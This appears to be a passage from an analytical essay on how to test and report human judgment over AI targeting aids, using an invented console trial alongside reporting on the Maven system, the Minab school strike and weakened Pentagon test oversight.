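Operators A and B share a score of 75, which does not show their different problems. Operator A knows what is on the road but still approves three-quarters of the wrongful strikes, and may need more authority to refuse or training in the rules. Operator B refuses nearly all of them while knowing less than half of the relevant facts, perhaps by rejecting any box with a low confidence figure. Operator B needs better information, and will probably start approving wrongful strikes when the aid is wrong with high confidence.

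In an average, a gain on one measure can also offset a loss on another. If a more comfortable console raised operator A's spare capacity from 85 to 100, A's average would still be 75 even if A refused only 10% of wrong recommendations instead of 25%.

Weighting the measures doesn't solve this, because the choice of weights determines whether A or B scores higher. If refusing wrong recommendations counts for half of the total and the other measures share the rest equally, A scores 58 and B scores 82. If the must-know questions count for half instead, A scores 82 and B scores 65. Workload and trust add another difficulty, because neither a higher nor a lower score is always better.

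Combining scores is particularly risky when they don't all measure the same thing, as the aeromedical study illustrates. Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload and concluded that the panel explaining the assistant's behaviour increased workload and made multitasking less efficient. But their published averages contradict this. With the scores converted back so that higher means better, multitasking efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 in the two sessions with the panel, and 0.62 and 0.64 without it. Either the table or the conclusion must be wrong. A statistical model could use the combined measures to identify which display an aviator had used with 97% accuracy, but this shows only that the displays had different effects, not which was harder to use. Readers can spot the contradiction only because the researchers also published the separate measures.

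A team that needs a single verdict can set a minimum for each measure and fail any operator or console that falls below any of them. If the minimum were 90 for both must-know questions and wrong recommendations refused, operator A would fail on refusals and operator B on must-know questions.

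## Deciding what a trial report may claim

Suppose a team tests the truck console on 20 operators in a simulator. Each operator sees 100 recommendations, including three planted errors: a wrong identity, civilians who arrive late, and fighters who surrender after the aid has labelled them. Each error has a matching case in which the aid is right. The operators refuse 51 of the 60 errors (85%) and approve 57 of the 60 matching cases. The office that built the console wants to report that a human exercises judgment over every strike. Whether the result supports that claim depends partly on how similarly operators would behave in a war.

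### How a trial differs from combat

| In the trial | In combat | Probable effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Operators know that evaluators are watching | Usually nobody watches how they decide | Too favourable, because they check more labels |
| The team may plant errors more often than the aid makes them | Errors may be weeks apart | Too favourable for errors caught, too harsh for correct recommendations refused |
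| Operators are rested and safe | They may be tired or afraid | Too favourable for fatigue, uncertain for fear |
| A mission lasts hours | A campaign lasts weeks or months | Uncertain, because attention fades but operators also learn where the aid fails |
| Nobody presses for speed | Commanders may want faster approvals | Too favourable, because operators have longer to check |
| The software stays the same | Developers update it | Unknown until someone repeats the test |

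The invented trial contains a hint of the second effect. Operators refused 15 of the 20 errors that came first in their sessions and 36 of the 40 that came later. If the first error made them more wary, the 75% refusal rate for first errors is a better guide to service than the overall rate of 85%. But with 20 operators, the true rate for first errors could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, and the gap between first and later errors could be due to chance.

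Some differences between trials and service make results look worse in the trial. Nobody is killed in a simulator, so an operator may approve a strike less carefully than they would over a real village. An operator in service may also have learned, after three months at the console, that the aid mistakes drilling equipment for guns at dusk, while a trial participant with two days of training has not.

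Testers can reproduce some of the missing conditions, for example by running the same cases at the end of a night shift or having a commander ask over the radio why the truck is still moving. They can't reproduce the fear of being killed. For conditions that nobody tested, the report should give the probable direction of the bias but not adjust the percentages, because a guessed correction would look more precise than it is.

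Updates are a problem because a more accurate aid can make operators worse at catching its errors. At 97% accuracy, the aid makes 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and operators who miss 15% of them let through 4.5. Suppose an update raises accuracy to 99%, so the aid makes only ten errors. If operators miss more than 45% of those because errors have become so rare, the update increases the number of wrongful strikes.

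### The pace of the campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gives some idea of the conditions a trial needs to cover. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence feeds, labels possible targets and suggests ways to strike them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total number of targets struck within a month at 13,000.

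A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone had to review each target. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, and fifty teams 72 minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers or the time they took. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' review windows were "exceedingly small", but O'Connor's article gives no times. His remark is a good reason to include short time limits in a trial, and the armed forces could take the actual limits from their own logs.

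On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that didn't communicate with each other. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

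These reports don't establish what any reviewer knew, how busy they were or how far they trusted the software. They do suggest an error to plant in trials, which a console trial could easily leave out. In it, the aid correctly repeats an outdated database entry, every screen matches it, and the only contrary evidence is a note in another system. A trial team could have reproduced all of this, as well as the number of cases each reviewer handled per hour.

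The team would also have to record whether participants could reach the note in the time they had. If they couldn't, their approval of the strike reflects the system they were using much more than their judgment. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* suggests keeping such exercises constrained enough for testers to know the ground truth, which is difficult when units manoeuvre freely against each other.

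A naval incident shows why such a trial may need more than one participant. In the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly fighter jets within about a minute, hitting the first and missing the second. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as an incoming missile. A trial with one operator couldn't test whether a warning like this arrives in time to stop a second shot.

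### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described another close call in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026. According to their article, an intelligence report circulated that spring said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. A longer extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) says that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only then, and found that a special operations command analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

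The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too much, but he notes that CNN's report doesn't show exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error was discovered. Without those facts, the diagnosis is a guess. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot, or may have doubted it but had no time or means to check.

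A trial of the final decision could have reproduced much of this, though not a real risk of war with China. Testers could give a staff a well-written report containing a false claim, vary whether the report discloses the use of AI, and record who asks for the original evidence and when. They could also start an exercise operation first, to see whether people still ask once aircraft are in the air. A console trial would have missed the problem because the error entered the process long before anyone had a target on a screen.

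### What official guidance asks for

There appears to be no official American, British or NATO pass mark for awareness, workload or trust. The American manual requires an evaluation of how users react to unexpected behaviour but doesn't specify what share of errors users must catch.

Many American programmes are required to maintain or improve situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* reports that most of the methods testers use to check this are questionnaires. The paper accepts a well-tested questionnaire for a system that might only affect awareness incidentally. For a system meant to improve awareness, it recommends stating which level of awareness should improve, measuring it objectively and comparing the result with the old system. This is sensible advice for choosing between displays, but a new console could improve on a bad old one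 and still leave operators unaware of civilians in a third of engagements.

The British and NATO standards also rely on the word "appropriate" and are no more specific. The NATO team's six dimensions of control don't define how much control is sufficient. So when a report says that operators "met the required level of awareness", the requirement probably came from the programme itself. The report should state the requirement and the date it was set.

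The American rules are also changing. The White House's June 2026 memorandum set an early October deadline for standard methods for testing national security AI. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in March that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026. A trial report should therefore name the version of each policy the team followed.

Independent review has become weaker. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, saying it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). He cut nearly 100 civilian posts (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems,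 watchdog warns*, 2026). The advocacy group POGO counts 99 programmes removed from the office's oversight list (*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Weapons on a faster acquisition path may get no review from the office. Its list included only 15 of these programmes in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO asked whether Congress's expectations now need to be backed by explicit requirements.

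*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. Readers can no longer assume that an independent office has examined a trial or that its assessment will be available, so the trial report itself has to contain enough detail for someone else to judge the trial.

### One finding in three versions

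The office could describe the invented trial in any of these ways:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Weak | Operators had the time, information and authority to refuse the aid's recommendations. |
| Fair | In a simulator, 20 trained operators using version 4.2 of the aid refused 15 of the 20 planted errors they met first and 36 of the 40 they met later. They approved 57 of 60 matching recommendations that were correct. They did worst when civilians arrived late, refusing 14 of 20 such strikes. In most of these cases, their decisions changed with the facts that made a strike unlawful. The trial did not test tired operators, missions longer than four hours or pressure from commanders. |
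| Overstated | The trial demonstrated that operators exercise appropriate judgment over every use of force. |

The weak version describes only the operators' opportunity to refuse, so it could be true even if they had approved all 60 errors. The fair version also describes how they used that opportunity, both in the planted errors and in the matching cases.

The fair version replaces "operators" with "20 trained operators", since the next group may be less experienced. It replaces "exercise" with past-tense verbs, because the trial covered particular decisions, not what operators do in service, and it replaces "every use of force" with three kinds of error in a simulator. It also drops "judgment". To restore that word, the office would have to define it and say which parts of the definition the trial tested. Changing decisions when the facts change is only one of the five conditions set out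 earlier, and the trial as described provides no evidence on whether operators weighed the rules.

Organisations that aren't selling a weapon can also overstate their findings. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence includes an assessment of a US Army exercise series, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS also describes how users can validate the AI's labels. These are good reasons to think that the software saves a lot of labour and gives people a chance to correct it. But CSIS doesn't report how many errors users caught with and without the system, so the claim about judgment quality goes beyond its evidence. A fair version would report the staffing comparison and say that the effect on judgment remains to be tested.

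### What a reader should demand

Someone who has to approve a weapon, or challenge a claim about one, should look for the following in the trial report:

1. The definition of judgment, with the date on which the team adopted it. A definition written after the results may simply describe whatever operators did well.
2. The number of planted errors of each kind, how often they occurred, and how many matching cases went with them. The 85% in the invented trial conceals a 70% result for civilians arriving late.
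3. Results for each operator, without names. In this trial, 13 operators refused all three errors, six missed one each and one missed all three. That last operator may be a bigger concern than the average.
4. The exact questions that operators answered, the correct answers, and which questions covered facts they had to know.
5. Everyone and everything the team excluded, and why. Dropping the operator who missed all three errors would raise the result from 85% to 89%. The team might have a legitimate reason, such as a broken screen, but it should report both figures.
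6. The version of the software, and every change since the trial. After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the contractor made dozens of changes to Maven, according to the Bloomberg reporting. A trial from January would describe a different product. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, as The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relates, so a result from one command may not apply to another.
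7. The conditions that the team didn't test. These may reflect the available ranges as much as the team's choices. DOT&E has itself reported gaps in the ability to test long-range attacks that depend on several networked systems.

If an item is missing because it is classified, an independent reviewer with clearance can check it and state publicly that they have done so. The office should claim less if nobody recorded the item.

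### Monitoring after fielding

Some of the trial's measures can easily continue in service. The console can keep recording consent times, refusals, expired recommendations and which sources operators open before approving. Freeze probes can't continue, and neither can planted errors on a live weapon.

The main thing missing from service data is whether the operator's decision was correct. When an operator refuses a strike on a truck and it drives away, nobody may ever learn whether it was hostile. Approved strikes are easier to investigate, but someone still has to investigate them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

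Such checks need to cover many approvals. The invented trial implies that about one approved strike in 200 would be wrongful if the aid is right 97% of the time. An audit of 100 randomly chosen approvals would then have a 61% chance of finding no wrongful strikes, and investigators would need to audit about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could find problems sooner by also examining the cases most likely to go wrong, such as very fast approvals at dusk, but they would need to report those separately from the random sample.

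Changes over time can show what to investigate. If the median consent time falls from four seconds to two by the fifth week, operators may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking. The log can't show which, but the fall is a good reason to run a simulator session with planted errors. Before fielding, the office should decide how large a change will trigger a session and who has the authority to restrict the weapon if operators do badly.

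These measures become less informative once operators know that their superiors are judging them by the results. If a commander requires at least five seconds before each approval, an operator can look at the truck for one second and wait for the other four. If the commander expects operators to refuse 5% of recommendations, someone who refuses 50 in 1,000 at random will meet the target while stopping only one or two of the aid's 30 errors. If operators are required to open the map, the log will record that they opened it, whether or not they used it. Rewarding speed gives operators who used to check difficult cases a reason to stop.

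The office can slow this decay by using the logs to assess the console and the training, and by keeping them out of individual performance reviews. It can also prefer measures that are harder to satisfy without checking the recommendations. An operator can easily wait five seconds every time, but can't consistently take longer over difficult cases than easy ones without noticing which are difficult. It is harder still to refuse planted errors and approve the matching correct recommendations without checking them, provided the team keeps writing new scenarios. If operators start to recognise the old ones, their scores will rise even if they check real recommendations less carefully than before.
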